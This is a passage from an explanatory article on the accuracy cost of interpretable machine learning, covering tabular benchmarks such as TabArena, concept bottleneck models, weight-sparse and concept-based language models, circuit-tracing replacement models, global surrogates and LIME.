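"Tuned and ensembled" means the benchmark tested the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then combined predictions from several of them. The two foundation models used their default settings.

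Elo ratings come from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected share of matches that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The scale has no natural zero, so Erickson and colleagues set the default random forest at 1,000. The tuned LightGBM is 156 points above the tuned EBM, which implies wins on about 71% of datasets. The EBM should lose to TabPFN-3.5 on about 97% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%, which is all but about one of the 51.

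However, Elo ratings do not depend on the margin of victory. If one model had an error of 10.00% on every dataset and another had 10.01%, the first would win every match and get a far higher rating, though few users would notice the difference.

### From wins to errors

Improvability, the other measure in the table, does depend on the margin. For one dataset, it is

(the model's error − the lowest error of any model) / the model's error

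and the leaderboard gives the average over all the datasets. The EBM's 20.6% means that, on average, the best model for a dataset has an error about 21% lower than the EBM's. The last column of the table converts these averages into errors on an imaginary dataset where the best model has an error of 10. This is only a rough guide, because the average of many percentages does not describe any particular dataset.

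On this rough conversion, the tuned LightGBM's error is only about 4% lower than the tuned EBM's, although it wins 71% of the time. At default settings, the EBM has a slightly higher rating than LightGBM but a slightly larger average shortfall, and the difference in ratings is well within the margin of error. The earlier findings of little or no gap therefore mostly hold for boosted trees. But opaque models have improved, and the best one is now much further ahead of the EBM. Kumo-Tabular's error is about 17% lower than the tuned EBM's, and TabPFN-3.5's is about 14% lower.

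For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena calculates error from a measure called AUC, so most of these errors are not shares of wrong decisions. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who repaid a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The error is the distance from 100%, so cutting an EBM's error by 17% would raise an AUC of 80% to about 83%.

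Kumo-Tabular beats the tuned EBM more reliably when predicting numbers than when predicting categories, but its error is lower by a similar proportion in both cases, about 16% for numbers and 17% for categories on the same rough conversion. The ratings reflect how reliably a model wins, so they make the gap look much larger for numbers. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 1,245 points on the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes and by 619 on the other 38. The tuned LightGBM leads the EBM by 365 points on the numerical datasets and by 114 on the others.

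### How readable are the EBMs in the table?

Each EBM row shows the result of combining several EBMs rather than a single EBM. By default, TabArena divides the training data into eight parts, fits eight copies of a model, each with a different part left out, and averages their predictions. Even the "default" EBM is an average of eight. The tuned and ensembled row combines several settings, each with its own eight copies.

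An EBM loses less interpretability from averaging than most models do. When predicting a number, the average of eight additive models is itself an additive model, and its income curve is the average of the eight income curves. But the copies may choose different pairs of features, and the average needs a heat map for every pair that any copy uses. For yes-or-no outcomes, each copy adds up its terms and then converts the total to a probability, so averaging the probabilities gives a model that is no longer exactly a sum of curves.

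A bank that wanted a single readable EBM would probably get somewhat lower accuracy than the table suggests. Erickson and colleagues found that every model they tested did much worse when they held out part of the data for validation instead of fitting eight copies. LightGBM would lose accuracy too, so it is unclear how the gap between the two models would change.

The leaderboard also has no row for GOSDT or any other small tree, so the EBM has to represent readable models in general. The choice of readable model greatly affects the measured accuracy gap, because the tuned EBM improves on the tuned linear model by about as much as Kumo-Tabular improves on the EBM.

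TabArena also tests models on each table as it stands. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could change the ranking, as the extra column did in the hallway example. *Interpretable Machine Learning* distinguishes these fixed datasets from real projects, where analysts go back and repair messy data. If a readable model helps them find mistakes, as in Rudin's work on manhole fires, a benchmark with fixed tables won't measure that benefit.

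Finally, TabArena includes only datasets where a random split into training and test rows is appropriate, whereas the bank has to predict next year's loans from earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets, some of which test models on later periods or new groups. TabPFN-3.5 leads the tuned LightGBM by 227 points on BeyondArena, compared with 449 on TabArena. The BeyondArena results don't include an EBM, but foundation models seem to have a smaller advantage on these harder tests.

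Very noisy data may reduce their advantage too. TabAbax's developers removed artificial tables in which the outcome was too hard to predict, and warn that the model may do worse on real data with weak signals, which they consider common. Rudin and Semenova expect simple models to do best on such problems.

### Danish college admissions

An average over many datasets may be a poor guide to one decision. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) used national data to study college admissions in Denmark. Danish colleges rank most applicants by their average high school grade, and 25–30% of students drop out. Nielsen and colleagues trained models to predict, before admission, which applicants would finish their degrees. Their main comparison used only information that the law allows, chiefly school grades and the chosen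 programme.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average grade and study programme | up to 64.6% |
| LSTM (a neural network that reads grades in sequence) | 67.4% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% |
| Boosted trees | 68.5% |
| Transformer (a newer kind of neural network for sequences) | 69.6% |

Logistic regression, the most readable of the trained models, did as well as boosted trees and better than one of the neural networks. The transformer beat it by 1.1 points, which is about 3.5% less error by TabArena's measure. Giving the simpler models all the available data, including family background and the applicant's other choices, raised their scores by up to 1.2 points. The extra data therefore improved scores about as much as the more complex model did, though some of it would be illegal or unfair to use.

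Nielsen and colleagues then asked what would happen if each programme rejected its lowest-ranked 10%. Among students admitted on their grades, those whom each model would have rejected had a graduation rate at least 9.8 percentage points lower than those whom the average grade would have rejected. The models were therefore better than the average grade at identifying students who would drop out, and logistic regression achieved most of this improvement.

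This supports the view that the gap is small when outcomes are noisy, but there is still a trade-off. An average grade is easier to understand than any of the models, because an applicant can calculate it and knows how to improve it. Replacing it with logistic regression, which is still readable, added about four points of AUC, while replacing logistic regression with the transformer added only one. The study did not test the newest foundation models, so the remaining gap could now be larger.

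### Using opaque models to build readable ones

Several groups have tried to narrow the gap by using an opaque model to guide how they build a readable one. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how an EBM chooses its interactions. The standard method, FAST, evaluates only pairs of features and ranks them by a quick estimate of how much each pair would reduce the remaining error. The paper's method, TabDistill, takes candidate interactions from a foundation model instead.

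TabDistill first gives the data to TabPFN-2, an earlier relative of TabPFN-3.5. For each row, it hides different combinations of features and records how the prediction changes. If hiding income and debts together changes the prediction by more or less than the sum of the changes from hiding each alone, the two features interact. TabDistill passes the few interactions that appear most often across the rows to an EBM. The EBM learns its curves from the real outcomes and makes the predictions itself, so it does not have to copy TabPFN-2 faithfully.

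Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. TabDistill's choices gave better average results than FAST's. They separately compared six models at predicting numbers, ranking them on each dataset from first to sixth by average error. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM with four interactions from TabDistill 2.26, and XGBoost 3.30. On average, the EBM therefore ranked above XGBoost, a popular opaque model, but below TabPFN, the foundation model that had guided it. Like Elo scores, ranks do not show how large the differences were. TabDistill can also choose interactions among three features, which do not fit on an ordinary heat map.

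*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a different way to handle interactions, called a conditionally additive local model, or CALM. In one dataset, bicycle rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days and around midday on other days. An ordinary GAM averages the two patterns into one curve. An EBM with pairs can represent both, but it used one curve and seven heat maps to show the effect of the hour in this dataset. A CALM draws one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the first adds 246 rentals to the prediction and the second subtracts 122.

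The method decides where a feature needs more than one curve by training XGBoost and looking for features whose effect on its predictions varies a lot from row to row. It then uses a small tree to split the rows into groups within which the effect is more consistent, and fits a curve for each group to the real outcomes. On average, this added about eight curves to a GAM, whereas an EBM needed about 15 feature pairs. In a small user study, people also read the curves more accurately than the heat maps used to show feature pairs.

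The test covered 24 datasets, and counted a difference as a win only if it was larger than the variation between repeated runs:

| CALM compared with | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pairs | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| EBM with pairs | 1 | 12 | 11 |

Where XGBoost beat the GAM, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. Allowing more splits raised this to 49% for numerical outcomes and 41% for categorical ones, but roughly doubled the number of interactions, so there is still a trade-off even among models that count as readable. XGBoost did no better than the plain GAM on five of the ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, but did better on 12 of the 14 with numerical outcomes. All of these comparisons used XGBoost at fixed settings, which is a much weaker baseline than current foundation models.

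### Is a list of similar cases an explanation?

TabDistill and CALM set the opaque model aside once they have learned from it. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, keep most of the foundation model and make only its last step readable. Their method, KernelICL, predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data:

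prediction for *x* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if past borrower *i* repaid and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. The network turns every applicant into a long list of numbers and gives larger weights to past borrowers whose numbers are closer to the new applicant's. If borrowers who repaid have 80% of the total weight, the predicted chance of repayment is 80%.

This change lowered accuracy only slightly. On 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the main version of KernelICL was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for TabICL, the foundation model it adapts. TabICL reached 83.3% when it averaged predictions from 32 variations of the input. But TabICL is now an older model. Its rating on TabArena's classification datasets is 1,405, about the same as the tuned LightGBM and 440 points below TabPFN-3.5. Nobody has yet shown that the leading models would lose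 as little accuracy from the same change.

The weights can also be spread over too many past cases for a person to read. Miftachov and colleagues measure this by the effective number of past cases behind a prediction, which is five if five cases share the weight equally. In the main version, this number averaged about 29% of the training data. A bank with 10,000 past loans would then have to read about 2,900 of them to check one decision. Another version gives equal weight to a fixed number of the nearest cases. With only five, it was right 81.3% of the time, about 1.5 percentage points less than when the number was chosen for each dataset.

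Even with five cases, KernelICL is not interpretable in the way that an EBM or a small tree is. A loan officer can see which past borrowers determined the prediction and calculate the result by hand, but cannot see why those borrowers count as similar to the applicant. An opaque network with many layers computes the similarity, so two applicants who look alike on paper might have quite different neighbours.

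Miftachov and colleagues examined the neighbours in one dataset, on diabetes. Compared with an ordinary nearest-neighbour method, KernelICL chose patients who were more alike in blood glucose and body mass index, two established risk factors. It also classified 75.3% of the 154 test patients correctly, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary method. This is some evidence that KernelICL's measure of similarity was sensible, but they caution that it needs clinical validation. The comparison also describes the average patient and doesn't explain any one prediction.

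Similar cases may still be useful to a doctor or judge who is used to reasoning from precedents. They are less useful to a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know which facts in the application counted against them. To find out, the bank would have to use a proxy or another method of explaining opaque models to examine how the network measures similarity.

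## Does interpretability cost more for images and language?

Making a model interpretable seems to reduce its performance or efficiency more for images and text than for tabular data, but how much more depends on how much of the model has to be readable. For language models, the reported effects range from a modest loss of performance to needing as much as 1,000 times the computing power for the same performance.

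### Why pixels and words are harder

Every column in the bank's table already means something to a loan officer, but the individual numbers that make up a photograph mean little on their own. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the model as about 150,000 numbers, each giving the amount of red, green or blue at one point. An analyst could fit a GAM with one curve per number, but the curve for the redness of one pixel would explain little, because that pixel may show fur in one photograph and a sofa in the next. The GAM would also be inaccurate, because recognising an object depends on combinations of many pixels. Words mean more by themselves than pixels do, but their meaning still depends on the words around them.

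Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that an analyst can swap any two columns of a table without losing information. Swapping pixels or words destroys information, because their positions matter. Unlike models that treat each feature separately, neural networks can use this positional information.

The readable units therefore have to be features that the model computes from the pixels or words, such as whether an animal has whiskers. Neural networks learn such features but rarely represent each one with its own neuron. Seet and colleagues describe the main obstacle, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron usually helps to represent several unrelated features.

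### Concept bottleneck models

One solution is to choose the readable units in advance and make the network use them. Koh and colleagues introduced this design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. To build one that recognises animals:

1. People choose a list of concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and label the training images with them. Another AI model can also do the labelling.
2. A neural network learns to give each image a score for each concept.
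3. A second model, often just a weighted sum, learns to predict the animal from those scores alone.

If *f* is the network that scores the concepts and *g* is the second model, the prediction for an image *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Training minimises

error in the final prediction + *λ* × error in the concepts

where *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a medical version that grades knee X-rays using signs doctors already look for, such as the space in the joint. A doctor who disagrees about one of the signs can correct it, and the model then recalculates the grade.

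Only the second step of the prediction is readable. A person can see that whiskers and a tail led to "cat", but not how the network detected whiskers.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) reports that early concept bottleneck models had "a significant drop in task accuracy" compared with unrestricted networks. This is because these models can base their final prediction only on a list of concepts written by people. If two species of bird share every listed concept, the model cannot tell them apart, even if the difference is obvious in the photograph. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the list, which rarely covers everything relevant.

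### Leakage

The concept scores may also carry information beyond the concepts they are labeled with, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network gives one image a score of 0.91 for whiskers and another 0.94. Both mean "yes", but if engineers train the two steps together, the network may learn to encode something else in the small difference, such as an indoor background. This can improve the final prediction, so when a concept bottleneck model is as accurate as an unrestricted network, some of that accuracy may come from leakage.

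*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing the concept's value would affect the output as the explanation predicts, but the label "sports" would leave out part of the reason. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the models still gave that concept a value. The models may have been guessing from the rest of the image, which a reader would not expect from the label.

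One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second step. Another is to stop errors in the final prediction from affecting how the network learns the concepts. Debot and Marra did both in their experiments. By contrast, concept embedding models replace each score with a list of numbers to recover accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage and may make the models less interpretable than the original design.

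Not everyone agrees that leakage is harmful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines a model with 22 values tied to named concepts and 500 unlabeled values. The usual measures did not show that it was less interpretable. When the experimenters corrected several of its concepts, it was more accurate than a strict bottleneck model with every concept corrected. The paper concludes that the claim that leakage reduces interpretability is unfalsifiable if the list of concepts is incomplete. This is a reasonable criticism of the measures, but someone who reads the 22 named concepts still doesn't know what the other 500 values contributed.

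### Side channels

Some models openly add unlabelled information through a side channel that runs from the image to the final prediction and bypasses the concepts. This often restores accuracy to the level of an unrestricted network, but the model may then rely on the side channel instead of the concepts.

Debot and Marra measure this with the Sidechannel Independence Score. They replace the side channel's output with a value that does not depend on the image, and count how often the prediction stays the same:

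score = (number of images with the same prediction either way) / (number of images)

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts contained everything the model needed. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for relying on the side channel, the models used the concepts more, sometimes with only a tiny loss of accuracy. In one test, a model judged from photographs whether celebrities were young. Its accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, and concepts such as grey hair replaced unlabelled values among its largest weights.

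In another test, models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits, which fully determine the answer. Even so, models whose second step was a weighted sum were either accurate because of the side channel or interpretable but very inaccurate. The hallway light posed the same problem, since two digits that are each 0 or 1 add up to 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Debot and Marra gave another model rules from a decision tree, and it achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence. As with tabular data, some of the apparent loss of accuracy from interpretability came from choosing the wrong readable model.

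### Weight-sparse transformers

A list of concepts is harder to write for a language model, which may have to handle any subject. Language models are usually transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and MLP layers process the information at each position. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6%.

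In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every neuron connects to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which most connections have a weight of zero, so each neuron affects only a few others. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. The share of weights they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

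They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform it. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and counted the connections inside. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text.

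The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention layer copies the type to the end of the text. A second circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This method suggested that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause the mistake, including in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is good evidence that the explanation describes what the model does.

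However, these were some of the easiest cases, since Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they seemed simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

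Gao and colleagues found that setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number fixed, made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the trade-off, giving both smaller circuits and better predictions, because training could place the connections in more ways.

So far, this has worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both model size and the amount of computation as obstacles.

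### Cheaper designs from 2026

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) kept the weights dense but restricted the information passing through them. Before each MLP layer, their ParityTransformer replaces the layer's input with a combination of a few features from a very large fixed set. A formula calculates each feature from its number in the set, so the model doesn't have to store them all in memory. The features have no preassigned meanings, and researchers still have to work out what each one represents. But the MLP receives only the chosen features, so they are part of the computation rather than a later description of it.

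Mack and colleagues trained dense models to almost the same loss as the ParityTransformers, then compared both on two standard tests. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word.

| Model | Training tokens | Loss | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ParityTransformer (1.3 billion parameters) | 20 billion | 2.808 | 38.5% | 31.1% |
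| Large dense model | 3 billion | 2.828 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Small ParityTransformer (203 million parameters) | 20 billion | 3.133 | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Small dense model | 2.1 billion | 3.135 | 34.6% | 22.9% |

The ParityTransformers did slightly better, but only after training on many times more text. Mack and colleagues estimate that the large ParityTransformer costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar ability. A version with extra training terms, meant to make its features more selective, had a somewhat higher loss of 2.842.

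Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, makes less of the model readable. It has 8 billion parameters and applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to language. Madsen and colleagues compiled more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model's last step gives each possible next token a score:

score = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + remainder

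This sum is exact, so a user can see how much each concept contributed and strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output. The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels, so they are a kind of side channel.

On average, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions, and the remainder accounted for the rest. But that figure includes the unnamed concepts, so a person could not necessarily understand 87.6% of a prediction. Another language model rated how well the words promoted by each named concept matched the concept's label, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The transformer that calculates the concepts also remains opaque, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

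To measure the effect of the concept step, they trained small models with and without it, using amounts of computation that varied about a thousandfold. They concluded that the step causes a small disadvantage that stays constant with scale. However, their fitted curves are a poor guide to much larger models. For models that predict the next token, the curves imply that unlimited computation would bring the loss down to 1.86 without the concept step and 1.19 with it. It is hard to believe that restricting a model would help that much. Madsen and colleagues think the curves are too steep because the large list of concepts held back the smallest models. The list took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they had predicted from the small models.

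Steerling-8B's average score was within about 10% of those of other open models of about its size, although they had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs' original announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reported that the other models had used 2 to 7 times as much data. The comparison shows that a partly readable model can be useful, but it does not isolate the effect of readability on the model's score, because Steerling-8B had less training and also generates text differently from most language models, by filling in hidden tokens.

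### The cost for leading models

| Design | What people can read | Largest size tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Whole circuits for simple tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| ParityTransformer | Features entering each MLP layer | 1.3 billion parameters | 8–14 times the training cost |
| Steerling-8B | Concepts contributing to the final scores | 8 billion parameters | Scores within about 10% of models with 2–16 times the computation |

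Models appear to lose more accuracy when people can read more of them. But the three groups used different data and measures, so the comparison is rough.

None of these studies trained a model as large as today's leading ones. Madsen and colleagues calculate that their concept step would make up less than 1% of such a model's parameters, but they did not measure how well the model would perform. A direct test would require training two models of that size on the same data with the same amount of computation, and restricting only one of them to be readable. It would also have to check whether people could still understand the readable model when it did difficult work, since a circuit for choosing a quotation mark may reveal little about how a model plans a long program. For images, Debot and Marra's evidence comes from celebrity faces and handwritten digits, which are much easier than images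 from a robot's camera.

### Replacement models

Nobody has shown how to build a leading model that is readable throughout, so another option is to keep the opaque model and study a proxy for it. The proxy can be an ordinary surrogate, which copies only the model's outputs, or a replacement model, which is also meant to copy the steps between input and output.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built replacement models. They kept the original model's attention layers but replaced its MLP layers with millions of features, at most a few hundred of which are active at each token. They trained the features to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs, with a penalty for using too many at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

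They built a replacement model for a small 18-layer model and another for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The best replacement for the small model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test was deliberately difficult, using only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%. The error for Haiku was 21.7%, even though its replacement had three times as many features.

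A proxy that differs from the original so often is not a reliable explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They calculate the part of every MLP output that the features missed and add it back:

original output = output from the features + error term

They also fix the attention layers' behavior to match the original. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

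The result is a graph of how active features influence each other and the answer. For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the answer. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less important ones. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many features and other nodes, but explains about 20% less of the model's behavior.

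The error terms are themselves unexplained. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the words in the prompt, and the other 39% began at error terms. The problem can be worse on unusual prompts. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but the graph for the disguised words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

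Holding the attention layers fixed leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. For example, when Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that was active on the correct option. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

Even where the graph looks complete, the original model may work differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the replacement model and made the matching changes in the original. The effects were fairly similar in the next layer, but the differences grew over later layers. They therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones by changing the original model directly.

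## How is an opaque model explained through a simpler one?

Building a surrogate requires only the ability to query the opaque model, so the same method works for a neural network, a random forest or a secret formula.

### Building a global surrogate

The bank could explain its neural network with a small decision tree in five steps:

1. Choose the inputs. The bank can use past applications, generate new ones or mix the two. The tree will imitate the network best where these inputs are most common.
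2. Label them with the network. The bank runs each application through the network and records either the decision or the predicted chance of repayment. The chance carries more information, since 60% and 99% may lead to the same decision.
3. Fit the tree to these labels, with a limit on its size. A larger tree can imitate the network more closely but takes longer to read.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting. These should resemble the applications that the bank will have to explain. If the network approves 90% of them, a tree that approves everyone already has 90% fidelity, so a score of 92% would not be impressive.
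5. Read the tree. A branch that refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income describes roughly how the network treats them. It is not evidence that such people default more often.

The third step has a general mathematical form. Among all the readable models *g* under consideration, the bank wants the one with the lowest value of

E[*ℓ*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*))] + *λR*(*g*)

Here *f* is the opaque model, *ℓ* measures how far two outputs disagree, and E is the average over the chosen distribution of inputs. *R* measures complexity, such as the number of leaves, and *λ* sets how heavily complexity is penalized. If *ℓ* is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match, the first term is 1 minus the fidelity.

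*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) gives a version of this objective and notes that existing algorithms for building readable models can solve it if the analyst replaces the true outcomes with the opaque model's outputs. GOSDT, for example, would then search for the tree with the best balance of fidelity and size.

The bank knows the true outcome only for loans it made, but the network can label any application, even an invented one. The network's labels, which replace the true outcomes, are also free of noise, because an ordinary network always gives the same output for the same input.

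The network's outputs contain no noise, which makes them easier to fit but removes one reason to expect a small model to do well. If repayment is very noisy, a small tree may predict it about as well as the network does, because much of the network's extra detail doesn't improve prediction. A surrogate still has to reproduce that detail. A five-leaf tree trained on repayments could therefore match the network's accuracy, even if a tree of the same size trained on the network's outputs had mediocre fidelity.

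Most surrogates have to agree with the opaque model only on a sample of inputs. Vidal and Ferry contrast these with "faithful" surrogates, which must agree with the model on every input in some region. An algorithm can construct a single tree that does this for a random forest, but the tree may be too large to read.

### How the sample shapes the surrogate

The choice of inputs can even reverse the surrogate's apparent explanation. Suppose an opaque model predicts the hallway light perfectly, so its output is "on" when exactly one of the two switches is up, and the surrogate is a decision tree that tests only one switch. If the first switch is up in half of the sampled inputs and the second is down in 95% of them, the best tree is "on if the first switch is up", with 95% fidelity. If the second switch is instead up in 95% of the inputs, the best tree is "on if the first switch is down", also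 with 95% fidelity.

The opaque model is the same in both cases. A four-leaf tree could match its predictions perfectly on either sample, so the choice of inputs matters most when the size limit is tight.

Past applications are realistic, but may include few unusual applicants. The bank could generate more by sampling each column independently, but some of the results would be impossible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The network never trained on anyone like that, so its output would be fairly arbitrary, and the tree might waste leaves on imitating it.

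A tree also has less data for each new question as it grows. If 1,000 applications are spread evenly over 64 leaves, each leaf gets about 16. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) addressed this with active sampling in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They first fitted a probability distribution to the training inputs. Before adding each question to the tree, they drew new inputs that met all the conditions leading to that point and labelled them with the opaque model. TREPAN had used a similar idea in the 1990s.

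The surrogate can also be a GAM, often called a GAM student because it learns from the opaque model as its teacher. Its curves would show roughly how the network's score changes with income, debts and other inputs. These curves could then be compared with those of a second GAM trained on actual repayments. If the score falls with age in the student but repayment does not fall with age in the second GAM, the network may be treating older applicants too harshly. However, the student needs extra terms to show interactions. Without them, it would describe the hallway model no better than the additive models predicted the light.

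### LIME: a surrogate for one case

A rejected applicant needs to know about only one decision, so a local surrogate may be enough. The best-known method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*

LIME first describes the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise. For a text, these are its words, and for an image, they are patches of similar pixels. It then creates many variants by removing random words or greying out random patches, and runs each variant through the opaque model. Finally, it fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, giving more importance to the variants closest to the original. The weighted sum *g* minimises

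Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

where *z* is a variant, *z*′ is the list of which parts it contains, and the sum runs over all the variants. The importance of each variant is

*π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

where *D*(*x*, *z*) is its distance from the original case *x*, and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variant at distance *σ* counts 37% as much as the original, and one at distance 2*σ* counts about 2% as much. The penalty Ω is zero if *g* uses no more than a chosen number of parts and infinite if it uses more. In practice, LIME approximates the solution by selecting the parts first and then fitting their weights.

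Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. But for one message, LIME gave large weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model had learned from a quirk of the data that would not hold elsewhere, which its accuracy score had not revealed.

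"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two ways the method can fail. First, the parts of the input that LIME uses in its explanation may not contain the reason for the prediction. For example, if a model classifies photographs as "retro" because they have a sepia tint, no single patch of the image explains that. Second, if the model's output curves sharply even among inputs close to the one being explained, no weighted sum of the parts can be faithful to it. The paper suggests measuring how well the sum fits the model's output on variants of the input and showing the user the result.

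### A worked example

Suppose the opaque model multiplies two numbers, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, and the case to explain is (2, 3), where the output is 6. Here the surrogate can use the two numbers directly. Measuring each from the case gives

*x*₁*x*₂ = 6 + 3(*x*₁ − 2) + 2(*x*₂ − 3) + (*x*₁ − 2)(*x*₂ − 3)

A weighted sum can represent everything except the last term, which is an interaction. If the samples are spread symmetrically around the case, that term averages out and the best fit is

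*g* = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 6

The surrogate matches the model exactly at (2, 3) and very closely nearby. At (2.1, 3.1), the model's output is 6.51 and the surrogate's is 6.5. An explanation based on the surrogate would be that, near this case, a small increase in *x*₁ raises the output by three times that amount, while a small increase in *x*₂ raises it by only twice that amount.

The same procedure at (4, 5) gives 5*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 20, so the weights are quite different there. The two surrogates compare with the model as follows:

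| Input | Opaque model | Surrogate from (2, 3) | Surrogate from (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| (4, 5) | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| (2, 10) | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The surrogate from (2, 3) gives 16 instead of 20 at (4, 5), but is exact at (2, 10), which is further away. Its error is (*x*₁ − 2)(*x*₂ − 3), so it makes no error if either input keeps its original value. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine where a local explanation stops working. At (3, 4), the two surrogates are equally accurate but have different weights, so output error can't be used to choose between them.

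In this example, a wider neighbourhood increases the average error but leaves the weights unchanged. For most functions, it changes the weights too.

### SHAP as a weighted linear fit

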